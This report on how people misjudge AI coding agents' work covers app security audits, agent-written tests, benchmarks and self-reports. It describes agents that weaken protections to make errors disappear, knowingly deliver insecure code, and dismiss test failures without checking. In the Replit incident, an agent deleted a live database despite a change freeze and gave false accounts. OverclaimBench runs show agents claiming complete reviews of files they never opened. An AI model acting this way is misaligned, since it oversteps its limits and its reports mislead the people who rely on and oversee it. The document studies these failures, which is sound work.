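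The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents write bad plans today. It is better evidence of how people react to a bad plan that reads well, since newer models write at least as fluently.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made the correct plans worse on average. "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)," one participant wrote. People with more experience of language models trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.38), but experience was almost unrelated to how well their trust matched the quality of the plans (0.05).

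People can make the same mistake when they look back at an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of those six participants noticed.

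In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong one, they often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the two displays were used with different tasks.

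For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added such a list to the agent's log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the list and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 with the ordinary log. One likely reason is that the ticks on the list followed the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still had a green tick beside it.

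## A working app with an open database: Moltbook and other vibe-coded software

For some faults, a working demo of an app is much better evidence than the look of a data analysis. But a demo gives almost no evidence about whether strangers can get into the app's database, as the makers of Moltbook discovered in early 2026.

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It became famous within days, and its founder announced on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." At the end of January, researchers at the security firm Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors. Within minutes they found a way to read and change the whole database without signing in (*Hacking Moltbook*).

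The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. An access token works like a password, so anyone who copied one could post as that agent. Some of the conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which put accounts outside Moltbook at risk too. The researchers also confirmed that they could change posts by editing a live one.

Moltbook's team needed four fixes to close the database, and finished the last one just under three hours after Wiz reported the problem. The first two fixes protected seven tables. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts. After the team stopped that, Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, discovered the open database independently, and 404 Media reported it.

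Moltbook's membership count was also a poor sign of success. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script, and the site had no way to tell an agent from a person pretending to be one.

### Why an open database looks the same as a closed one

A web app has a part that runs in the visitor's browser and a database that stores the information. In many older designs, a program on a server sits between the two, checks who is making a request and fetches only what that person may see. Many vibe-coded apps leave this program out. Moltbook used Supabase, a database service that lets the browser send requests directly to the database.

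The page needs a key to do this, and anyone can read the key because the page's code is in the visitor's browser. Supabase intends the key to be public. The key mainly identifies the project, and what is supposed to protect the data is row-level security, rules inside the database that determine who may read or change each row. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the public key gave access to everything in it.

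Suppose a customer called Anna signs in to the shop owner's booking app. Her browser requests Anna's bookings, and the page shows her two haircuts. The page would look the same without any rules, since her browser requested only those two rows. The difference appears when someone edits the request:

| Request | Result with proper rules | Result without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's browser requests Anna's bookings | Anna's bookings | Anna's bookings |
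| A stranger who has not signed in requests all bookings | Nothing | Every customer's bookings |

When the owner clicks through the app, it sends only requests like the one in the top row. No button in the app sends the request in the bottom row, but a stranger with some technical knowledge can write it in a minute.

A demo can show that a customer is able to book a haircut. Security requires that some things never happen, such as a stranger reading the customer list, whatever request anyone sends, and even a thousand successful bookings would not prove that. The demo runs equally well whether the database is open or closed, so it should not change the owner's confidence in the app's security.

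A missing rule can even make a demo go better. If the agent writes a rule that is slightly too strict, Anna's calendar stays empty and the owner complains. The quickest fix is to loosen the rule until the bookings appear, and nobody complains if it ends up too loose.

### How common the flaws are

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines how common flaws like Moltbook's are by auditing 200 apps that were live on the internet.

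Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where people share code, for traces that two popular tools leave in published projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a folder with a recognisable name, and the app builder Lovable adds its name to the page's description. The search found 74,800 projects. They removed those that were too small, too large or poorly documented, which left 38,078. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of all recorded changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code.

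This left 9,041 apps, 96% of them web apps. The median app had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days to build. Of the 8,695 web apps, 984 were online, and the researchers drew their 200 at random from those.

Two AI coding agents then examined every app, each using two different sets of security instructions. Their 800 reports contained 11,150 suspected flaws, many of them duplicates. The researchers merged the duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live app, which reduced the number to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers separately examined every remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

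Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and the median among those was six flaws. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical, 47% high, 25% medium and 9% low. These are percentages of flaws, so the share of apps with a critical or high-rated flaw may not be 65%. In one of the worst cases, a healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information and allowed an attacker to take control of its server.

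Three types made up 60% of all flaws:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Number of flaws | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | People can see or change things they should not | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | The app treats a visitor's text as code or commands | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | The app does not properly establish who someone is | 176 | 51.5% |

The audit seems to have missed little. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing its results and found nothing new. The audit's method also caught 96% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an app used for testing security tools.

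The 91% applies to apps whose makers had put them online, presumably because they seemed to work, so it is close to a rate of silent misses for this proxy. It may not hold for apps with private code or apps built with other tools. The selection also depended on how much of the code an AI had written, and some of the makers may have been professionals. Many of these apps may never attract an attacker, even if they have an exploitable flaw.

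Deng and colleagues also looked at the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose. In 658 cases (55%), the agent had left out a protection that nobody had asked for, such as a check on the server that a visitor is allowed to do something. Another 174 flaws (15%) came from designs meant to make a demo work, including dummy encryption. In 100 cases (8%), the agent had made an error message go away by weakening a protection, much as in the empty calendar example.

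One login page asked for an email address and a password but never checked the password. The agent had left a note in the code to add the check later, followed by "For now, just log them in." An owner who tested the page with the right password would not have noticed the problem, because the login would have worked.

### Apps that anyone could open

Red Access, an Israeli security firm, looked for a simpler problem: apps that show private information to anyone who types in the address. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify let people publish apps under their companies' domains. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* explains that the researchers found the apps by searching for those domains on Google and Bing.

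In an article it contributed to The Hacker News (2026), Red Access reported more than 380,000 publicly accessible "web assets". About 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) put the number with sensitive data at about 5,000. The lower figure is probably right, because WIRED reported close to 2,000 and TechTarget reported 40% of 5,000, which is 2,000.

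Most websites are supposed to be public, so the 380,000 is not a count of leaks. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, made this point in reply, and the company that owns Base44 argued that some of the exposed data looked like test data. WIRED could not confirm that the data it saw were real. But the apparent owners of a few dozen apps confirmed to Red Access that they had exposed data. Axios verified several exposed apps itself, including one with internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

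These figures don't give the rate at which vibe-coded apps leak (2,000 out of 380,000 is about 0.5%), because the researchers concentrated on apps that looked corporate and did not search for apps on owners' own domains. Such a count might also miss an app like Moltbook, whose pages were meant to be public and whose problem was in the database behind them. Red Access sells a product for monitoring vibe-coded apps, so it has a reason to describe the problem as large.

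The researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Owners can easily overlook this because the app looks the same to them under either setting.

Popularity does not reliably expose such faults either. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 flaws, six of them critical, in an app with more than 100,000 views. The app had leaked data on more than 18,000 users.

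### Whether human programmers do better

Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written apps in the same way, so the 91% cannot show that AI agents write less secure software than people do. They do list figures from OWASP, a group that tracks security flaws in web applications generally, where 3.74% of applications had broken access control, compared with 64% in the audit.

The figures are far apart, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, because OWASP's data cover different kinds of software and come from different detection methods. Using four AI reports per app, followed by a test on the live site, will find more vulnerabilities than a routine scan. A fair comparison would put human-written apps of similar size and purpose through the same audit.

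The benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* comes closer to comparing people and agents on the same work. It has 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects. SWE-Agent, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of them and secure code for 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its working solutions were insecure. The benchmark is strong evidence that working code can be unsafe. But it can't show that people do better, because the researchers chose only requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. The model is also well over a year old.

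Companies with professional programmers have also left data open. Red Access's founder, Dor Zvi, compared the exposed apps to an earlier wave of leaks from Amazon's cloud storage, when Verizon and other large companies exposed records by using the wrong settings. As WIRED notes, many security experts partly blamed Amazon for making the settings confusing.

A professional developer can make the same mistake as an agent, but is more likely to know that access rules exist and to have a colleague who will check them. The shop owner may have neither the knowledge nor the colleague, which is a reason to expect more flaws to survive in vibe-coded apps, though nobody has measured how many more.

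### What a green security scan means

App builders now offer automatic security scans, which could supply some of the expertise the owner lacks. The value of a clean result depends on what the scan checks, and Lovable's first scanner checked too little.

In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing a request, he could read the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he and a colleague then tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's own showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, about 10%. This is far below the 91% in the later audit, but their script visited only home pages and tested only for this flaw.

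Lovable released a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule was right. A rule that let everyone read everything would therefore have passed.

When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the database seemed to restrict requests from signed-in users. But when he removed the part of the request that identified him, the restrictions disappeared. He could read the data again and add a record marked as paid without paying. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, rates the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

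Lovable's scans have improved since then. Before an app goes online, automatic checks now look for tables without access rules, rules that let everyone in, packages (ready-made pieces of code) with known flaws, and certain connections that let AI assistants use the app without signing in. But according to Lovable's documentation, these checks do not cover mistakes in the app's own code, such as weak limits on what each user can do, so they could have missed the login page that ignored passwords.

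A more thorough scan reads all of the code. It is free and usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, but in most cases it runs only if the user starts or schedules it. Users can normally publish an app even if a scan has found critical problems, unless their workspace administrator has blocked this. Lovable warns that "No issues found" means only that the last scan found nothing, and that a result applies to one version of the app. A later change can introduce a vulnerability that was not there when the scan ran.

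Replit's free automatic scan is narrower. It compares the packages in an app with public records of known flaws, according to Replit, so an app can pass even if anyone can read its database. Paying customers can also have an agent review the code, and a more advanced test examines the running app from outside. Replit tells users that even a scan of the code "is not a complete security review".

A scanner also can't determine with certainty what the owner wants. A rule that lets every signed-in person see all appointments may be right for an app that only the hairdressers use, but in an app for customers it would reveal everyone's bookings. The scanner has to infer the intended use from the code, which may itself reflect the agent's misunderstanding.

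Passing a good scan can be weak evidence that an app is safe. Suppose 910 of 1,000 apps are flawed, as in the audit, and a scan passes every sound app and catches 70% of the flawed ones (an invented figure). It will pass 90 sound apps and 273 flawed ones, so an app that passes still has a 75% chance of containing a flaw. The scan is still well worth running, because it finds 637 flawed apps that a demo would have missed.

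### What an owner can check

The shop owner can do better than click through the app as a satisfied customer would. The useful checks are attempts to do something that ought to fail:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the app in a private browser window without signing in | Pages that show private information to anyone | Data that strangers can request directly from the database |
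| Sign in with a real customer's email address and a wrong password | A login that accepts any password | Ways around the login page |
| Book as one invented customer, copy the address of the booking page and open it as another | Customers who can see each other's bookings | Access for people who have not signed in at all |
| Run the most thorough scan available, and repeat it after every change | Missing access rules and common mistakes in the code | Rules that are wrong for this particular business |

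If one of these attempts succeeds when it should fail, the owner should take the app offline until someone repairs it. If they all fail, the owner has ruled out some of the easiest ways in. Moltbook could have passed the first three tests, since Wiz got in by sending requests that visitors wouldn't normally send. Linkable might also have passed the third, because its restrictions applied only to signed-in users.

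An owner could ask the agent to send such requests itself and show the results, but then the system that built the app would also be the one testing it. The agent should at least state in its final report whether it tried to get in as a stranger.

Instructions at the start can help too. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to do the same job again. They varied one condition at a time and ran each version three times. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the same or a similar flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. These were the results when they changed the conditions:

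| Change | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asking for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Giving the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Giving detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code takes almost no effort and no expertise. Asking the agent to review its own changes made a difference so small that it could be chance. Detailed technical instructions backfired, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgment, so an owner should not paste in a specification they don't understand. The experiment tested only whether one particular flaw returned, and a run that avoided it may have introduced others.

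In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw. An owner who sees a security warning should therefore ask for a fix before publishing, even if the app works.

Owners need to check settings more than once, because the company behind the tool can change what those settings do. Lovable made projects private by default in 2025, after finding that many users had misunderstood what "public" meant. In February 2026, as The Stack reports, the company accidentally reopened access to users' conversations with the agent on public projects, a change that an owner's test in January could not have caught.

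Lovable advises users to consider a review by a security professional if their app will hold sensitive data. Deng and colleagues go further and recommend treating vibe-coded apps as prototypes that people should not casually open to real users. For a small shop, a full professional review may cost more than the app is worth, but the owner can still limit the damage from a leak by collecting less data. A booking needs a name, a time and perhaps a phone number. An open database cannot reveal a date of birth or home address that the app never asked for.

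## Tests written by the agent that wrote the code: BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc

An owner who asks an agent to check an app it built often gets back a list of passed tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on an input and compares the result with an expected answer. Whoever writes the test chooses both the input and the expected answer, so a passing test shows only that the program does what the test's author expected for that input.

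Suppose the shop owner wants a 10% discount for customers who have made more than five bookings. The agent misreads this as "five or more" and writes:

```
def discount(bookings):
    return 10 if bookings >= 5 else 0
assert discount(5) == 10
```

The first two lines are the app's rule, which gives 10% off to anyone with at least five bookings. The third line is the test, which checks that a customer with exactly five bookings gets a discount of 10. The test passes, although this customer should pay the full price. The agent based both the rule and the test on the same misreading, so correcting the rule would make the test fail.

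Someone who had read the request correctly would expect no discount at five bookings, so their test would expose the fault. Researchers look for such faults with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Two benchmarks from late 2026, BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc, compare agents' own checks with hidden tests. In both, an agent receives a series of requests and builds on its own earlier work without being told whether that work was right.

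### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, arranged real changes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI attempted every chain eight times. Each request opened a new conversation, so the agent could see the current code but had no memory of writing it. After each request, the researchers ran hidden tests for that request and the earlier ones.

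The results include three success rates that are easy to confuse:

| What the researchers counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Requests done singly | About 95% |
| Requests done within a chain | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| Whole chains that worked at the end | 51% on average |

The rate within chains is lower mainly because old mistakes stay in the code. A request in a chain counts as complete only if nothing from earlier requests is still failing. Agents introduced a new failure in 8.6% of requests. In another 18%, they introduced no new failure but left an older one in place.

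A small failure rate also compounds over twenty requests. If h is the chance that a chain with no faults so far goes wrong at the next request, the chance that it gets through n requests without a fault is

P(no fault after n requests) = (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 4%, 44% of chains get through all twenty, and if h is 5%, 36% do. The measured rate was between 3% and 6%, depending on the model, and did not fall as the chains went on. Agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking something that had worked, which is in line with the formula. The 51% is higher because it reflects only the state of the project at the end, so it includes chains in which the agent later repaired the damage.

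An owner who tried only the newest feature would miss many of these faults. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature worked but the agent had broken something older.

Cuadron and Gupta trace one such case, which they chose for its clarity. Request 8 was to add three markers that programmers can put above a piece of code to turn it into a command. Each had to work on its own, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 built them correctly. Request 9 was to let programmers combine the markers. The agent, working in a new conversation, noticed that the markers were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two of the three stopped working on their own. The agent's checks of the combination passed, but two hidden tests for request 8 failed for the rest of the chain. Four other models failed the same two tests.

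An unnoticed mistake also makes the next request harder. The researchers gave three models the same requests, starting once from code with an unnoticed mistake and once from the developers' correct code. The models failed 22% to 29% of the requests when starting from the faulty code and 6% to 14% when starting from the correct code, though for one model the difference could be chance. Models did nearly as well building on agents' code that had passed hidden tests as on human code, so the extra failures come from the mistakes and not from a generally poor style of programming.

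Some of the recorded failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Models wrote the requests from the developers' tests and other models audited those requests, but people have not yet reviewed them. An AI judge that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. BOBA-Bench also covers only Python, and many of its projects are small.

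### What a passing test is worth

For *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks in four programming languages and checked each task by hand. The benchmark has 73 software features, each developed in two to ten stages. They tested ten agents, including one built on a model from their own company, Tencent. Each agent worked through all the stages of a feature in one long conversation. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features.

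In FeatureArc, the agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. In BOBA-Bench, agents missed 8.3% of requests when their last test run had passed and 8.6% overall.

From these figures one can work out how often a passing run appears in right and in wrong work, which, by Bayes' rule, determines what it is worth:

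| Benchmark | Work that was right | Passing run in right work | Passing run in wrong work | Chance the work is right, given a passing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | 91.4% | 61% | 59% | 91.7% |
| FeatureArc | 50.4% | 77% | 70% | 52.7% |

In both benchmarks, a passing run is almost as common in wrong work as in right work, so it should barely change anyone's confidence.

The BOBA-Bench row measures whatever checks the agents chose to run. These included tests that the project already had, so the row does not isolate the tests that agents wrote themselves.

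Comparing all stages at once could also mislead, for example if agents' tests tend to pass on easy tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same task, using 161 stages on which some agents finished with passing tests and others with failing ones. Of the agents with passing tests, 52.9% had done the work correctly, compared with 47.9% of those with failing tests. If a user had accepted only the work with passing tests, almost half of the work they rejected would have been correct.

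Agents' own tests were least reliable in stages that followed a failed one. Agents finished 713 of these stages with their own tests passing, but only 24.5% of the 713 passed the hidden tests. AI judges reviewed the records and found that in 95% of stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. A researcher independently labelled a sample of 60 stages and agreed with the judges on 56.

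Code could also fail the hidden tests when the agent's own tests covered every stated requirement and passed. Wang and colleagues examined 239 such stages, each of which was either the first in its feature or came directly after a stage that had passed. In 54%, the agent got the logic wrong or misread the request, as in the discount example. In another 24%, it missed a case or left part of the work undone.

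The agent could have worked out what the hidden tests required. One of the researchers took 60 of these stages and looked for the source of the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. The written requirements stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14.

Tests can also pass because they never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that agents had proposed to real projects. Half of the proposals that altered a program's code did not change its tests. Where agents did include tests, the researchers measured whether these ran any new lines that the project's existing tests had missed. They did in 23 of 64 Java proposals and 136 of 605 Python proposals. In some of the remaining Java proposals, existing tests already ran every new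 line. But in three quarters of the remaining Python proposals, the tests the agent added did not run the code it had changed.

The lines that handle errors were tested least. The tests missed 81% of them in Python and 86% in Java. In a booking app, those lines might control what happens when a payment fails halfway through, a case the owner is also unlikely to try.

Reading the tests does not help a non-expert much, because bad tests can look thorough. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of almost 180,000 test files written by agents with about 25,000 written by people. The agents' files tried a wider variety of awkward inputs, such as zero or an empty list, and used precise comparisons almost as often as the people's did. The study did not examine whether the expected answers were right.

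### When the test is wrong and the code is right

A bad test can also reject good code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone. They then ran each model's tests on the developers' correct code and on wrong code that model had written for the same request.

| Model that wrote the tests | Tests that passed the correct code | Tests that caught the wrong code |
|---|---|---|
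| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Ideal tests would score 100% in both columns, while tests that passed or failed code at random would have two scores that add up to 100%. Only GLM-5.2's total is well above 100%, and its tests still passed less than half of the correct code. The figures for wrong code are rough, because each model's figure comes from only 7 to 20 projects.

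When a test fails, an agent therefore has to find out whether the code or the test is at fault. The agents in FeatureArc rarely did. They finished 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of those they said the failure was unrelated to their work or had been there before. They had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321. An owner who is told that a test fails for unrelated reasons can ask the agent to run it on the version from before the change and show the result.

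### Why agents should still write tests

Writing tests can nevertheless help an agent produce better code. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had three models write tests first and then the code, and let them revise both after each run. The models filled in 455 missing functions in real Python projects, and succeeded if their code passed the projects' own tests, which they could not see. Compared with a widely used coding agent, the method raised the success rate from 61% to 78% with GPT-5-mini, from 84% to 91% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 53% to 59% with a smaller Qwen model.

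Yu and colleagues argue that writing a test first makes the model spell out what the code should do, but thinking up tests was probably not the main source of the gain. On a separate set of short programming problems, they changed only the prompt. Asking the models to formulate tests before answering beat the best alternative prompt by less than two percentage points. Gains were larger in the experiment where the agent could also run its tests and correct them.

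These results are compatible with those from BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc. An agent that uses tests to improve its code keeps revising until they pass, which means much of the incorrect code it delivers will also pass. The tests may have helped it remove many errors, but the final pass reveals little about the errors that remain.

Agents' tests are also good at protecting code that already works. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) studied 240 working projects. The researchers removed the human-written tests, had three agents write new ones, and planted small faults in the code. The agents' tests caught 72% to 82% of the faults, while the original tests caught 63%. The agents' advantage was smaller on larger projects.

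Those agents started from correct code, so they could take many expected answers from what the program already did. That approach works badly if the program is wrong. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs by one of the agents and found that it had kept faulty expectations in 11% of them. In some cases the agent had recognised the program's behaviour as an error but still written a test that required that behaviour.

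The shop owner can still use such tests. Once the owner has confirmed by hand that cancellations work, the agent can run a test of cancellations to check whether it broke them while adding discounts. BOBA-Bench offers some support for this, since two models did 4 to 5 percentage points better on the next request when they could see the developers' tests for earlier requests. However, those tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on.

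### Asking a second model

If an agent's tests repeat its misreadings of a request, another model might catch those misreadings. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with all ten models as reviewers. Each reviewer judged 2,180 pieces of work, half of them wrong, and each wrong piece was matched with a correct one by the same model for the same request. Reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting the work.

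They were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, but they erred in different directions. Seven reviewers accepted most of the wrong code, and the three OpenAI models rejected about half of the correct code. These four show the range:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
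| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling them apart. The shop owner from the earlier illustration was 79% confident after a smooth demo, and approval from an invented second reviewer raised that to 85%. Approval from a reviewer with Opus 5.5's error rates would raise it only to 82%, and approval from one with Opus 4.8's error rates would add less than one percentage point.

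This was a hard test because an agent had already submitted every wrong piece as finished. Reviewers might do better on cruder mistakes, but an owner who asks for a second opinion on finished work wants to find the mistakes that the first agent missed.

Several models accepted wrong code more often when they had written it themselves. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'. An owner who wants a review should therefore use a different model from the one that built the app.

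Even different models share blind spots. When two models both failed in a chain, they first went wrong at the same request in 45% of cases, compared with about 5% expected if the positions of their failures were unrelated.

### Telling the agent that it failed

Agents are better at repairing errors than at finding them. In FeatureArc, they noticed an earlier error in only 50 of the stages that followed a failure, but they repaired it in 34 of those 50.

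Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents could repair a miss when an outsider told them only that verification had failed and the work did not meet the request. When they sent this message in the same conversation where the agent had done the work, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their misses in one attempt. After a successful repair, the models failed the next request about as rarely as if they had never made the mistake.

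When the researchers sent the message after every failed request except the last in a chain, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. In the original conversation, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after the bare message and 46% to 47% when the message named the failing tests. It took about three rounds of the bare message to repair as many, and more than 40% of the misses remained even after eight rounds.

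Complaining in the original conversation also seems to work better than starting a new one. When the bare message came in a new conversation, Opus 5.5 repaired only 17% of its misses and GPT-6.1 only 13%. The earlier experiment used different models, so the comparison is rough. When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 45% and GPT-6.1 repaired 37%.

A non-expert need not worry much about complaining by mistake. The researchers sent two models false complaints about correct work, and when they did so in the original conversation, the work still passed about 98% of the time. Wrongly rejecting one correct piece in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, but rejecting one in two cancelled most of the benefit. False complaints were riskier in new conversations, where they led some models to break working code in up to 11% of cases.

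The researchers had an important advantage over a shop owner, because they used hidden tests to find every failure, while an owner sees only some. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of help from a user: explaining how to fix a fault, pointing out what goes wrong, reporting only that something failed, and giving no feedback. The owner cannot explain the fix, but can often point out what goes wrong when the fault is visible. If the fault is an open database, or a flaw that allows double bookings but that nobody has triggered, the agent gets no feedback, which is the condition FeatureArc tests.

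The owner should therefore try each feature before asking for the next, and retry the important older ones. If the owner can book the same Saturday slot from two phones, they can tell the agent that both customers received a confirmation and only one should have. This report is more informative than "verification failed", and it gives the agent an expected result that doesn't come from its own reading of the request.

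## The agent's word that the work is done: OverclaimBench and an audit of real reports

An owner who never opens the tests or the code will still read the agent's final report, which tells the user what the agent did and found. In July 2025, an agent's account of its work turned out to be badly wrong for Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses.

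Lemkin spent more than 100 hours vibe coding an app with Replit's agent and posted about it on X. About a week in, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and false statements about a test of the code. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that the agent later deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

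The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. But The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's public quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim without reading any code. He later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's word if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

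Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating the database an agent works on from the one customers use. Lemkin's app had a single database for both, which his team had not realised.

Replit confirmed the deletion, but the evidence that the agent made false reports comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when a database query came back empty, but that explanation deserves no more trust than the agent's other reports.

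### Files the agent never opened

A single incident can't show how often agents misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench to measure it. An agent receives a folder of files, reviews them and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder:

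| Task | Files to review | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | A fraud alarm sets off no response |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | The service checks permission only for the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | A step in a proof is wrong |
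| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Eight were commercial models running in their makers' own software. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, running in Claude Code. Every folder was small enough for each commercial model to take in all its text at once. The instructions did not pressure the agents to cheat, and each agent was asked to explain how it had decided what to cover.

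To find out what an agent had read, the researchers searched everything its tools had returned. They counted a file as touched if this output included at least one line that appeared in no other file. A line read by a helper agent counted, but the file's name alone did not.

Another AI model then compared each report with the list of untouched files. Suppose an agent opened 80 of 100 files. If it writes that it reviewed only the 80 files that handle payments, that is an admission. If it lists its findings and doesn't mention the gap, that is an omission. If it writes that it read all 100, that is an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it contains an omission or an overclaim.

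| Result | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched, admission | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched, omission | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched, overclaim | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

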